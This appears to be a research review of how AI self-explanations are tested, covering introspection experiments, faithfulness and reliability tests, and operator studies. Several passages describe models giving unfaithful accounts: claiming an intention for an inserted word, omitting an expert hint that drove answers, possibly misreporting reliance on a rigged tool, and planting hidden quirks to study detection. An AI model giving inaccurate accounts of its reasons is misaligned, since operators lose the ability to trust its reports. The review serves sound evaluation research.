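*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. A model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a different model trained on records of that behaviour. But models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. According to *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), reports of internal states can also change with the framing of a task while the state stays fixed.

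A more direct approach is to change a model's activations and test whether the model can detect the change. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To obtain a pattern for "all caps", Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a prompt in capital letters and subtracted those for a control prompt. Lindsey then added the pattern to the model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. In one case, the model replied that it did and linked the thought to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before it had written anything that could have revealed it.

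Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both from 2025, did best, but they succeeded only about 20% of the time, even when the injection used a suitable layer and strength. Lindsey concludes that "failures of introspection remain the norm". Correct reports may also include invented details. For example, nothing confirmed the model's description of the all-caps thought as "overly intense".

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to "why did you do that?" Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it didn't belong, then asked about it. The model normally said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the reply, the model said the word was intentional. The model apparently uses its earlier activations to judge whether it meant to do something, which contradicts the claim that models have no access to them. Its report of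 an intention was still false, because it had not chosen the word. In classic psychology experiments, people similarly gave confident reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether the models in such experiments detect an injection or only notice that something is odd. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with a concept. Two publicly available models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, reproduced Lindsey's result but also reported injections in many of the new trials. Even when asked to choose between a manipulated prompt and manipulated activations, the models could not reliably tell which had occurred. The researchers could not test the Claude models because outsiders have no access to their activations. They consider the evidence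 for introspection insufficient but do not conclude that models cannot introspect.

Zou, Sun and colleagues respond with a harder task in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026). They gave a model ten labelled positions in a text, injected a pattern at one of them or at none, and asked which position had changed. Three smaller models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families named the right position in 44% to 66% of injected trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. Accuracy fell below chance when the injected patterns were random but the same size, so the models were not simply detecting a large disturbance.

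Zou and colleagues also traced how the models produced these reports. They examined attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. A small group, the "gate heads", influenced whether the model reported a change. One or two others, the "router heads", influenced which position it named. When the researchers redirected the router heads to a different position, the models most often reported that position.

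This is good evidence that the reports depend on internal states. Whether this counts as introspection depends partly on the definition. Zou and colleagues count detecting an internal anomaly as introspection under certain conditions, while Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own states as such. The ability was also uneven. The researchers kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in preliminary tests, and when the digit labels were shuffled, the Llama model reported a change in 87% of the trials where there was none.

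*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can detect a change without being able to identify what changed. Neither ability would be enough to answer an operator who asks "Why Tuesday?" The agent would have to identify which of its internal states led to the recommendation, and none of these experiments tested that.

### Reading the activations instead

Researchers can also examine a model's activations without asking the model about them. A team at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, in a study that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses as a benchmark. A map of the model's internal features showed one for Texas becoming active before the model answered "Austin". When the team replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento",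 which confirmed the cause that the map had suggested.

The same method could test the agent's claim about the wind. A researcher would look for activations that represent a calm Tuesday, change them to represent a windy one, and see whether the recommendation changed. However, each map takes a lot of human effort, and its features come from a surrogate model.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a quicker method that uses two adapted copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short English description. The other, the reconstructor, reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for bringing the reconstruction closer to the original. In the Claude models tested, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

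In one published case, researchers rigged a tool's output, and the model ignored it and repeated its earlier answer. Descriptions of the model's activations referred to a stored answer instead of the tool's result, and a map of its features supported this. If an agent in that position told its operator that it had relied on the tool, the descriptions would give the operator reason to doubt that claim.

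Šekrst and Geld object that successfully reconstructing an activation from its description doesn't show that the description is true. A description may contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does, just as a library's shelf mark locates a book without describing its plot. The readable English isn't evidence of accuracy either, because the developers first trained the verbaliser on summaries written by Claude and then penalised it for departing from that style.

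Changing the activations provides stronger evidence. In one test, the descriptions suggested that a model writing a couplet planned to end a line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions and used the difference to alter the model's activations. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time, so the state did influence the rhyme. But Šekrst and Geld point out that such tests can't always establish what the state is. In another test, the change could have altered a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and the model would have responded the same way in each case. They report that Anthropic reads the descriptions for recurring themes instead of relying on single claims, and confirms findings by other methods.

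An operator who uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't see its activations. They can still rerun the agent without the remark about Tuesday, which tests a stated reason better than asking the agent again. Reading activations could be most useful for finding causes that nobody thought to vary.

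## How is an explanation tested for validity?

An explanation is valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. An answer to "why did you do that?" is supposed to name what produced the action, so testing its validity means testing its faithfulness. If a software agent cites the operator's remark about Tuesday as its reason, one test is to rerun the agent without the remark and see whether its action changes. Asking the operator whether the reason sounds right measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

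Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that it is dangerous to confuse a convincing explanation with a faithful one, which accurately describes how a program reached its prediction. In their example, a judge reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst possible outcome, because the judge will believe it and act on it. Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human opinion out of tests of faithfulness altogether, because people who understood the program well enough to recognise a faithful explanation wouldn't need one.

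They don't accept better decisions by users as evidence either. Suppose a program highlights the words in a text that supposedly led to its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will tend to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and so make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the program reached its answer.

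Researchers can test an explanation by comparing it with the system it describes. The weakest tests need only a log, while the strongest require rerunning or altering the system.

### Agreement with the trace

The simplest test is to check each fact in the explanation against the system's trace, as Vineis and colleagues do for software agents. A pass shows only that the system recorded the fact. The survey drone's "I turned back because the motors were at 60 degrees" would pass if the trace contained that temperature, whether or not the temperature affected the decision.

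*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) reports a looser version of this test. A vision-language model received a robot's observations, its task and the plan it carried out, then explained why the task failed. The researchers compared these explanations with reasons written by experts for RoboFail, a collection of 100 simulated and 30 real robot recordings. The explanations scored 0.60 out of 1 for similarity in meaning, and a language model acting as judge gave them 0.76.

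Scores for how closely a model's explanation matches an expert's are hard to interpret. "The robot dropped the pot because its gripper opened too early" and "the robot dropped the pot because it was too heavy" are similar sentences but call for different repairs. Experts who worked from the same recordings as the model could also have made the same mistakes. Even a correct label such as "dropped the pot" explains why the task failed but not why the controller opened the gripper.

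### Agreement with the controller over many states

If an explanation describes a general rule, researchers can apply the rule to many states and count how often it matches what the controller did. Jacovi and Goldberg call this match fidelity. Hayes and Shah, whose program describes controllers with predicates, separate two types of error:

- **Understatement** is the false negative rate: of the states where the controller takes the action, the share that the description misses.
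- **Overstatement** is the false positive rate: of the states where the controller does not take the action, the share that the description wrongly includes.

Suppose a learned drone turns back in 100 of 1,000 recorded states, and the description is "I turn back when the battery is low."

| | Drone turns back | Drone carries on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description fits | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Description does not fit | 10 | 870 | 880 |
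| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Understatement is 10 ÷ 100, or 10%, and overstatement is 30 ÷ 900, or 3.3%. The description agrees with the controller in 960 of the 1,000 states, but an operator who sees a low battery and expects the drone to turn back will be wrong in 30 of 120 such states, or one in four. The overstatement rate is much lower because it divides the same 30 errors by all 900 states where the drone carries on, most of which nobody would have expected to cause a return.

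The problem gets worse as the action gets rarer. If the drone turned back in only 10 of the 1,000 states and both error rates stayed the same, the description would fit 9 of those states and 33 of the others, so it would be wrong in almost four out of five of the states it fits. Reports of the two rates should therefore also include how often the description is wrong when it applies. Which error matters more depends on what the operator is worried about. Someone afraid of losing the drone should look at the 30 states where it carried on with a low battery, while someone planning the day's photography may care more about the 10 unexpected returns.

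An explanation can closely match a system's behaviour and still give the wrong cause, as with the drone that learned to turn back after 25 minutes and ignored its battery. A close match can also come from general knowledge, without access to the system. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of three classifiers, which predicted diabetes, credit risk and reoffending. The score was how often an explanation correctly implied whether a change to a case would raise or lower the classifier's prediction, so guessing would score 0.5. A language model with no access to the classifiers scored 0.74, higher than every method with access.

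The researchers suspected that the language model was relying on prior knowledge of subjects such as diabetes, so they removed the most important feature from each classifier's data, such as blood glucose or the number of prior crimes, and retrained the classifiers. On the reoffending data, the language model's score fell from 0.78 to 0.54, barely better than guessing. The researchers' own method, which queries the classifier, still averaged about 0.70. The comparison was somewhat uneven, since two of the rival methods did not receive a description of the data, and retraining may have changed the classifiers in other ways. Still, the drop is a good reason to doubt an agreement score on any task where common sense predicts the controller's behaviour.

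### Predicting behaviour in new situations

A harder test is whether someone who reads the explanation can predict what the system will do in states that the explanation doesn't cover directly. Mayne and colleagues used this test for language models' explanations of their own answers. Kim and colleagues used it for controllers that play Crafter, a video game in which a character gathers materials, makes tools and meets monsters.

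One test uses three game-playing controllers trained with different rewards. One seeks diamonds, another hoards items and the third avoids attacking monsters. General knowledge of the game is less useful here, because two controllers can take the same action in the same state for different reasons. For each explanation, a language model writes five predictions, such as what the controller will do if a certain item disappears. A program then makes that change in the game and runs the controller, so the language model doesn't judge its own predictions. The explanation's score is the share of predictions that come true.

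Across 41 scenarios, a language model without explanation tools scored 0.14 for faithfulness and 0.99 for fluency. A dashboard of standard tools had the highest faithfulness score among the existing methods, at 0.20, but scored only 0.26 for fluency.

An explanation that passes contains correct information about how the controller behaves beyond the event it explains. However, the tests in this study came from the explanation itself, so one that made a few safe claims could get easier tests than one that described a complicated strategy. Kim and colleagues therefore advise reading the score alongside a separate rating of how informative the explanation is.

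The choice of new situations also affects the result. Mayne and colleagues discuss a model that answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. To predict whether the model would also say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader needs the weight it assigns to a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention. A wrong prediction would therefore reveal little about the explanation. But if the new case is too similar to the old one, it may not show how several factors interact.

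Predicting a system's habits is not enough to establish why it took a particular action. For example, a drone that nearly always turns back because of its battery may have turned back this time because of a faulty wind sensor.

### Changing the named cause

Researchers can test an explanation of a single action by recreating the event, changing only the condition that the explanation names, and running the controller again. If the action changes, the condition affected it.

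Kim and colleagues built this test into their explaining program. A language model drafts an explanation and splits it into claims, such as that the character made a stone pickaxe because it was prioritizing iron. The program can then remove the iron from the scene and check which action the controller would choose. If the controller still makes the pickaxe, the program marks the claim as refuted and removes or rewrites it. If the action changes as the claim predicts, the claim can stay.

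Explanations tested this way scored 0.46 on the prediction test, compared with 0.17 for the same system without the tests. To check whether the improvement came just from writing a second draft, the researchers had another version reconsider and rewrite its explanation without testing any claims, and it scored 0.18. When both versions started from identical drafts, the one that tested its claims did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios.

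More than half of the predictions still failed, and the method used about 39,000 tokens (units of text) per question, compared with 15,000 without the tests. The study also did not include a version that could query the controller equally often without targeting particular claims, so some of the gain may have come from the additional information.

Changing an input to test an explanation can give misleading results. Painting a pedestrian out of a camera image might leave a smear, and the car may respond to that instead. Mayne and colleagues found that one automatic editing method made breast cancer records medically inconsistent. A condition can also make a difference to the outcome without being a useful reason for it, like the oxygen in the *Challenger* explosion.

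The test can also reject a true cause. On the drone's sixth strip, the low battery and the strong wind were each enough to produce the outcome. Changing either one alone leaves the outcome the same, so Kim and colleagues' rule would mark both reasons as refuted. Testing one change at a time assumes that each part of the input contributes independently, which is part of what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption.

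Testers can check an explanation by changing the suspected causes together as well as separately. For example, four runs can cover every combination of low or full battery and strong or light wind.

Testing combinations of conditions takes many runs when nobody knows which conditions belong together. Ten candidates need only ten single changes, but they form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. A quicker check keeps the named condition and sets all the others to normal values. It needs only one run per candidate and can identify a condition that is enough by itself to produce the action, although somebody has to decide what "normal" means. It will miss causes that work only in combination, so when one change has no effect, the program should conclude only that the condition made no difference by itself.

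### Planting a known cause

All these tests start with an explanation and look for evidence against it. Researchers can also create a cause themselves and check whether it appears in the explanation. For example, Gilpin (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, inserted errors into existing driving data to evaluate a system that explains vehicle faults.

*HEXAR* (2026) describes a way to test explanations with a real robot, a TIAGo home assistant in a studio apartment. The researchers caused 20 kinds of failure or odd behaviour, for example by shortening a time limit in the speech software, putting obstacles in the robot's way or giving it an incorrect plan. For each kind, they wrote down the root cause and three questions a user might ask. They recorded 60 runs and gave the same recordings to all three explanation methods, so that no method got easier events than another.

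A method can also miss a planted fault because the evidence wasn't available to it. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) addresses this in a simulation where a robot picks up objects and puts them down. The simulator selects a cause and a severity for each failure. The researchers train a small classifier to identify the cause from one sensor's data. If it succeeds, the data contain enough information to find the cause. To check that the answer hasn't leaked into the data some other way, they scramble the labels and train the classifier again. Its accuracy should drop to the level of guessing.

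When researchers know the right answer, they can also find out why explanations go wrong. *RAIDER* (2025) presents a language-model agent that correctly explained problems with a robot's actions in 88.83% of cases. In 47.4% of the failures, the agent had not made all the necessary checks, and in 26.3% it had the information it needed but drew the wrong conclusion. These percentages are consistent with a total of only 19 failures, so the breakdown is rough.

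For language models, researchers can plant a reason by training. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the tastes of 100 characters, such as a Macbeth who is shopping for a condo. Each character compared options on five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100, and the character always chose the option with the higher score:

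score = (weight 1 × value 1) + ... + (weight 5 × value 5)

The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character but never showed them the weights. Because training may not produce exactly the intended weights, they then gave the models new choices and used their answers to calculate the weights they were using. These were close to the intended weights, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match.

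In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they would weigh each attribute. These reports correlated with the weights they actually used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense because the weights were random; Macbeth, for example, was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. Before training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01. The trained models' reports therefore contained information about their choices, but a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the weights.

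Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models answered by introspection. Training on the choices may also have taught the models to describe themselves in a way that matches those choices.

### Do planted-cause results carry over to ordinary use?

The same study offers some evidence that training can improve these reports. After further training on examples of correct reports about the planted weights, the models were asked about characters whose tastes had not been planted. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. But because these weights were not random, common sense can again shape both the choices and the reports.

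A faithfulness result for one version of a model may not apply to the next, even if the two versions behave almost identically. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) also planted random preferences and followed a 32-billion-parameter model through its training. Early on, the model scored 0.82 for following the preferences but only about 0.25 for reporting them faithfully. Later it scored 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. Smaller models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, made good decisions but had negative scores for faithfulness.

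How researchers plant a cause also affects how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small language models to each have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to discover the quirks from the models' activations.

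One technique, in which a second language model answers questions about activations, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. When a new model learned the quirk by imitating the outputs of one of the original models, the rate fell to 16.3%, although the quirk was equally strong. It was only 5.6% when the imitated model had learned its quirk from pairs of better and worse responses. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the texts usually used to plant quirks are unnatural in style and may leave traces that make the quirks easier to find. Ordinary models don't acquire their habits from a small set of such texts, so high scores on planted quirks may overstate how well these methods work on ordinary models. The study tested methods for reading activations, though, so it is only indirect evidence about the explanations that models give in words.

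*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that a model with a planted behaviour should show that behaviour reliably and remain about as capable as the original, since studying a damaged model teaches us little about how capable ones work. The paper compares earlier projects and reports that several measured how often the planted behaviour appeared but not whether the model could still hold a general conversation.

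*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* simulates failures that each have one cause from a fixed list. A real failure can have two causes, or one that isn't on the list. An explaining program that is good at choosing from the list could then confidently name the wrong cause.

### When nobody knows the true cause

No one can list everything that influences a large neural network's decision, so an explanation can't be checked against a complete answer. Researchers can still choose one possible influence and test for it. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) used a familiar influence, a remark that an expert had chosen a certain wrong answer. The remark made three language models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to give that answer. Explanations cited the remark as an influence in at most 1.8% of cases for three of the four models in the study, and in 6.4% for the other.

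These numbers show that the explanations left out a real cause, but not whether the network ignored the remark while writing its explanation or used it without mentioning it. To find out, Eftekharizadeh looked for an activation pattern that corresponded to the remark, altered that pattern, and measured whether the probabilities of the next words in the explanation changed.

Almost any change to a network can shift its output a little, so this test needs a control. In the most promising case, the pattern matched the remark very closely and had a larger effect than a random pattern of similar shape. Eftekharizadeh then repeated the whole procedure with scrambled labels, so the resulting pattern had no connection to what the remark said. This pattern still produced 61% to 76% of the original effect. A researcher who used only the random pattern as a control would have reported a success.

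None of the three main models passed all the controls. A fourth passed on one measure, but the alterations in that test differed in size, which may explain the result. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that a link between the remark and the explanation is "not established", because the network could carry the influence in a pattern or place the tests did not cover.

Jacovi and Goldberg recommend that researchers measure how faithful an explanation method is for a particular task or range of inputs, rather than classify it as faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation simpler than the process behind it leaves something out, so a critic can always find a case where it fails. For a learned survey drone, the measure might show that the named cause passes 95 of 100 replays in steady wind but only 60 of 100 in gusts. The operator would then know to check the log after a return on a gusty day.

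## How is an explanation tested for reliability?

An explanation is reliable if the same question about the same event gets the same answer whenever nothing relevant has changed. If the survey drone's explanation of one flight, based on the same log, is "the battery was low" on Monday and "the wind was strong" on Tuesday, the operator doesn't know which problem to fix.

A reliable answer can still be invalid. A drone that explained every return with "the motors were hot" would be consistent, even if motor temperature had no effect on its decisions. Flouro and Chadwick (2026) give an example from a small language model in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*. They asked the model to name the largest planet, using ten different wordings. The original model's answers included Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, and it gave none more than twice. After they compressed the model, it answered "the sun" six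 times out of ten.

### What to change and what to keep

To test reliability, researchers change something that shouldn't affect the answer and see whether it does. For the drone's return after the sixth strip, the tests might be:

| Test | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | "Why did you turn back?" twice | The same causes |
| Reword it | "What made you come home?" | The same causes |
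| Change an irrelevant detail | Give the field a different name in the log | The same causes |
| Remove an irrelevant part of the log | Delete the motor temperatures | The same causes |
| Remove a relevant part of the log | Delete the wind readings | The battery, and a warning that the wind data are missing |
| Ask later | The same question a week after the flight | The same causes, unless new evidence has arrived |

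In the fifth test, the answer should change. If the program still reports a wind of 15 m/s after someone deletes the readings, the number came from another source or was made up.

Psychologists use similar versions of the first two tests to check questionnaires. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) applies their terms to language models, using "test-retest reliability" for repeating a prompt exactly and "parallel-forms reliability" for rewording it. According to the paper, repeating is still necessary at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words, because small rounding differences or an unannounced update by the provider can still change the output.

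Rewording tests also need to repeat the original question unchanged, because some answers would have changed anyway. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 19 science problems. They submitted each problem unchanged, then paraphrased it, reordered its facts, lengthened it, shortened it, and set it in an academic or business context. They counted a solution as stable if its similarity to a reference solution changed by less than 0.05. Qwen3-30B-A3B was the most stable model, at 79.6%. Hermes-4-70B was stable in only 50.7% of cases, although its solutions were closer to the reference on average (0.67 against 0.51). Textual similarity is a rough guide to whether a solution is right, and the study tested solutions rather than explanations of actions, but the same changes could be made to an operator's question.

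If a reliability test rewords a question, the new wording must keep the question's meaning. Changing "Why did you turn back?" to "Why did you turn back instead of landing?" adds a foil, an alternative the answer has to address, so a different answer isn't a sign of unreliability.

The way people access a model can matter as much as the wording. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) compares metaphor ratings from two separate sessions with GPT-4o-mini. For English metaphors, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.98 or more through the programming interface, but at only 0.66 to 0.91 through the ChatGPT website. A developer who tests explanations through the programming interface could therefore overestimate how consistent they will be for an operator using a chat window.

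An explanation can legitimately change when there is new evidence. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues' program first gave two possible reasons why an underwater vehicle was spiralling up, then gave only one, with more confidence, once it had more data. Repeating the first answer would have been a fault. If a technician finds that the drone's wind sensor was broken, the explanation should likewise include that. A tester can separate these cases from unreliability by holding the log and the software version constant, because any change that remains can't come from new evidence. An operator can't do this, so it helps if the new answer includes what has changed since the old one.

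### Counting agreement

Before counting matches, the tester must decide which answers count as the same. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that the final messages of software agents matched word for word in under 5% of cases, even when the agents had made identical tool calls. "The battery was low" and "I was running out of charge" should count as a match, so the tester compares the causes rather than the wording.

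Suppose a language model explains the drone's return from the log. A tester asks it the question in 20 wordings, and it names the battery 14 times and the wind 6 times. One measure is the share of answers that give the commonest cause, which is 14 ÷ 20, or 70%. Flouro and Chadwick use this measure. Another is the share of pairs of answers that agree:

- all pairs: 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190
- pairs that both name the battery: 14 × 13 ÷ 2 = 91
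- pairs that both name the wind: 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15
- agreement: (91 + 15) ÷ 190 = 106 ÷ 190, or 56%

The second figure is the chance that two operators who used different wordings would hear the same cause. It is less impressive than it sounds, because with only two possible causes it can't fall below 47%, which is the 90 matching pairs produced by an even split of ten and ten.

The 56% doesn't show why the answers differ. The model may pick its words partly at random, so the same question can get "battery" one time and "wind" the next. Or particular wordings may make it more likely to name one cause. To find out which, the tester can ask each wording ten times. If "What made you come home?" always gets "wind" and "Why did you turn back?" always gets "battery", the wording is responsible. If every wording gets a mixture of answers, the differences are due to chance.

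Both causes may be real. On this flight, either one would have been enough, so all 20 answers are true but incomplete. This can be established only by rerunning the controller under changed conditions, not by asking the language model more questions. A model that named both causes each time would score 100%.

People also disagree about causes when they read the same log. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which three experts read 289 records of software agents working together and marked every step they thought had contributed to a failure. Of the marked steps, 16% were marked by all three experts, 28% by two and 56% by only one. GPT-5.1 also picked different steps when it analysed the same record several times. The paper concludes that many failures have more than one defensible cause. In its example, one analyst thinks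 the agents should have searched the web first, while another accepts starting with code.

Some of this disagreement could be error, since the experts worked from the records without rerunning the agents. Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) asked them for the one component mainly responsible and the one step where the failure began. Their agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking for a single answer may raise agreement even though the failure is just as complex.

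One approach, recommended by In and colleagues, is to run a model several times and rank the causes by how often they come up. For most of the models they tested, ten runs matched the experts' ranking better than three did. With 20 runs, the drone's operator would get "battery (14 of 20), wind (6 of 20)", which is more useful than either answer alone. But these counts measure how often the model mentions a cause, not how much the cause mattered.

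### A tool that changes nothing

Szeider's *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* tests whether a language model's reports about itself stay the same when only the language around them changes. The experiment used GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, all at temperature 0. Each model acted as an agent that had to submit data to a system. The task was impossible because the system rejected every submission and gave a new requirement, but nobody told the models this. With every tool call, the model had to describe its current state in a few words and rate how unpleasant it was, from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

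Each model had one tool besides the submission tool. In half of the main runs, this was a "reset" tool, described as clearing internal caches and returning the system to a neutral state. In the other half, it was a status check described in plain technical language. Both tools only added text to the conversation. Their descriptions and replies differed, but the task was the same, and no model completed it in any run.

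There were ten runs for each model with each tool, or 80 in all. Szeider compared the rating a model gave when it called the second tool with the rating it gave at the next call:

| Model | Change after the reset tool | Change after the status check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |

Ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after a call to the reset tool and stayed lower for several calls. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, averaged 4.00 when it called the tool and 2.67 five calls later. The short descriptions changed less than the ratings. Words such as "calm" and "hopeful" became slightly more common, but the increase was not significant.

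The models chose when to call the tools, and a model that calls the reset tool when its rating is at a peak would probably give a lower rating next time anyway. The status check partly controls for this, since the models chose when to call that too. The difference between the two tools was clear for Claude Opus 4.5 but not statistically significant for GPT-5.1, whose ratings were already low. The paper's claim that all four models failed is therefore weakest for GPT-5.1.

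Another 80 runs tested which part of the tool was responsible. With the original description and a neutral reply, ratings fell by an average of 1.29 points, about as much as before. With a plainer description and the original reply, GPT-5.1's ratings did not change, while the other models' fell by between 0.63 and 1.61 points. Szeider concludes that the description was the main influence, but the plainer description still offered "a fresh start", so it wasn't entirely neutral.

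In a final 40 runs, the models were instructed to base their ratings only on whether submissions were succeeding and to ignore talk of "strain" or "baseline". Gemini's and Grok's ratings still dropped after they used the reset tool. Claude Opus 4.5 never used the tool under these instructions, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to give a clear result.

The models may have written whatever suited a story about relief, or the description may have changed something inside them that they then reported accurately, as a patient who takes a sugar pill may really feel less pain. The experiment can't distinguish between these two possibilities, and in both cases the ratings are a poor guide to how the task is going.

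The experiment tested reports of a state, not reasons for an action, so it doesn't show that answers to "why did you do that?" are equally easy to shift. It is directly relevant to an operator who relies on an agent's statement that it is confident or making progress. Szeider suggests testing such statements by adding a step that sounds important but does nothing, such as a message that calibration is complete. A tester could use the same test on the drone's explanations by adding "battery diagnostics finished" to the log, with no readings, and checking whether the model then cites the battery more than 14 times out of 20.

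### Asking again for the top three causes

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tested whether a language model gives the same reasons for a decision when it receives the same input again. In one task, the model matched an invented client with one of 13 financial advisors and listed the three facts about the client that most influenced its choice. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt and listed the three most important types of risk. They then counted how many of the three positions in the list changed when they repeated the input.

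| | Model names the causes freely | Model picks from a fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an advisor | 93% of positions changed | 24% |
| Rating a prompt | 86% | 24% |

Much of the instability in the first column comes from wording, because the count treats "savings" and "money available to invest" as different causes. The fixed list removes such differences, but about a quarter of the positions still changed. A designer can make this improvement with little work, because a predicate dictionary that already holds the operator's phrases can serve as the list.

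The steadier lists could still be wrong. Pawar and colleagues changed one fact at a time and recorded how often the recommendation changed. In 58% of the advisor cases, at least one fact the model had left out affected the recommendation more often than the weakest of the three it had named. Each fact's rate came from only three trials, so a few of these cases may be due to chance.

Changing the prompt can reorder the causes too. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether two records described the same thing, such as two listings for a Nikon camera, and how much each field had contributed to the decision. They used three prompts: a plain request, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with ten worked examples. They compared each model's rankings of the fields across prompts using Kendall's tau,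 which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.5 means that two rankings put three-quarters of all pairs of fields in the same order. Tau was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-8B, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5.

Ten worked examples in a prompt could change how a model makes the decision, and a new ranking might then be correct. The low agreement is therefore weaker evidence of unreliability than it would be if the prompts had differed only in wording.

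Teofili and colleagues also repeated every experiment five times at temperature 0, and their overall scores varied by less than 5%. But individual answers can change even when the overall score is stable. In *CrossProjection* (2026), a test on views of buildings, one model answered 46 of 96 questions correctly in each of two identical rounds. Between the rounds, ten of its answers went from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. A reliability test should therefore compare the answers for each event across runs, as well as the average scores.

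### Fixed rules and language models

A program that computes its answer from the trace by fixed rules gives the same answer every time. Koeman and colleagues' "why did you do that?" button searches backwards for the last event of a certain type, so on the same trace it always finds the same event. If the button were used to ask the same question about the drone 20 times, all 190 pairs of answers would match.

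Rewording is harder for such programs, because many accept only questions in a set form. Perera and Veloso's office robot accepts freer wording, but its table of phrases changes as people use it. If "usual" comes to mean the average, the same question about the same log can get a different answer a month later. Programs that rely on random simulations, such as CEMA for automated cars, fall in between. Their answers can vary from one set of runs to the next, unless the designer fixes the starting point of the random numbers or uses enough runs to make the differences negligible.

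A more reliable explanation can also be less informative, because it may omit the same cause every time. If the drone's code checks the battery first and stops there, a rule-based explanation built on that record will cite the battery 20 times out of 20 and never mention the wind. The language model's explanations matched in only 56% of pairs, but an operator who asked it several times would probably learn about both problems.

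A designer can combine fixed rules with a language model, letting the rules find the causes and the model write the sentence. The causes then stay the same from one answer to the next, but the wording may still go wrong. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues use this approach in their robot. Among its rewritten explanations, they found one of 941 words that was much harder to read than the text the rules had produced. They advise designers to check the output for their own application and adjust the prompts. An automatic check could also compare the causes in each sentence with those the rules found, and fall back on a template when they differ.

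## Do the explanations help operators?

Explanations can always name the true cause and still not help the people who read them. The survey drone's operator might like the explanation "The battery was low and the wind was strong" but not know what the drone will do in a strong wind with a full battery. Studies with human participants measure four outcomes, and one often improves without the others.

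| Outcome | For the drone's operator | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Did I like the explanation? | Ratings on a questionnaire |
| Understanding | Can I predict when the drone will turn back? | The person's predictions, compared with what the system does |
| Calibrated trust | Do I rely on the drone when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong? | How often the person accepts right and wrong decisions, counted separately |
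| Task performance | Do I finish the field sooner and lose fewer drones? | Time, errors or completed tasks |

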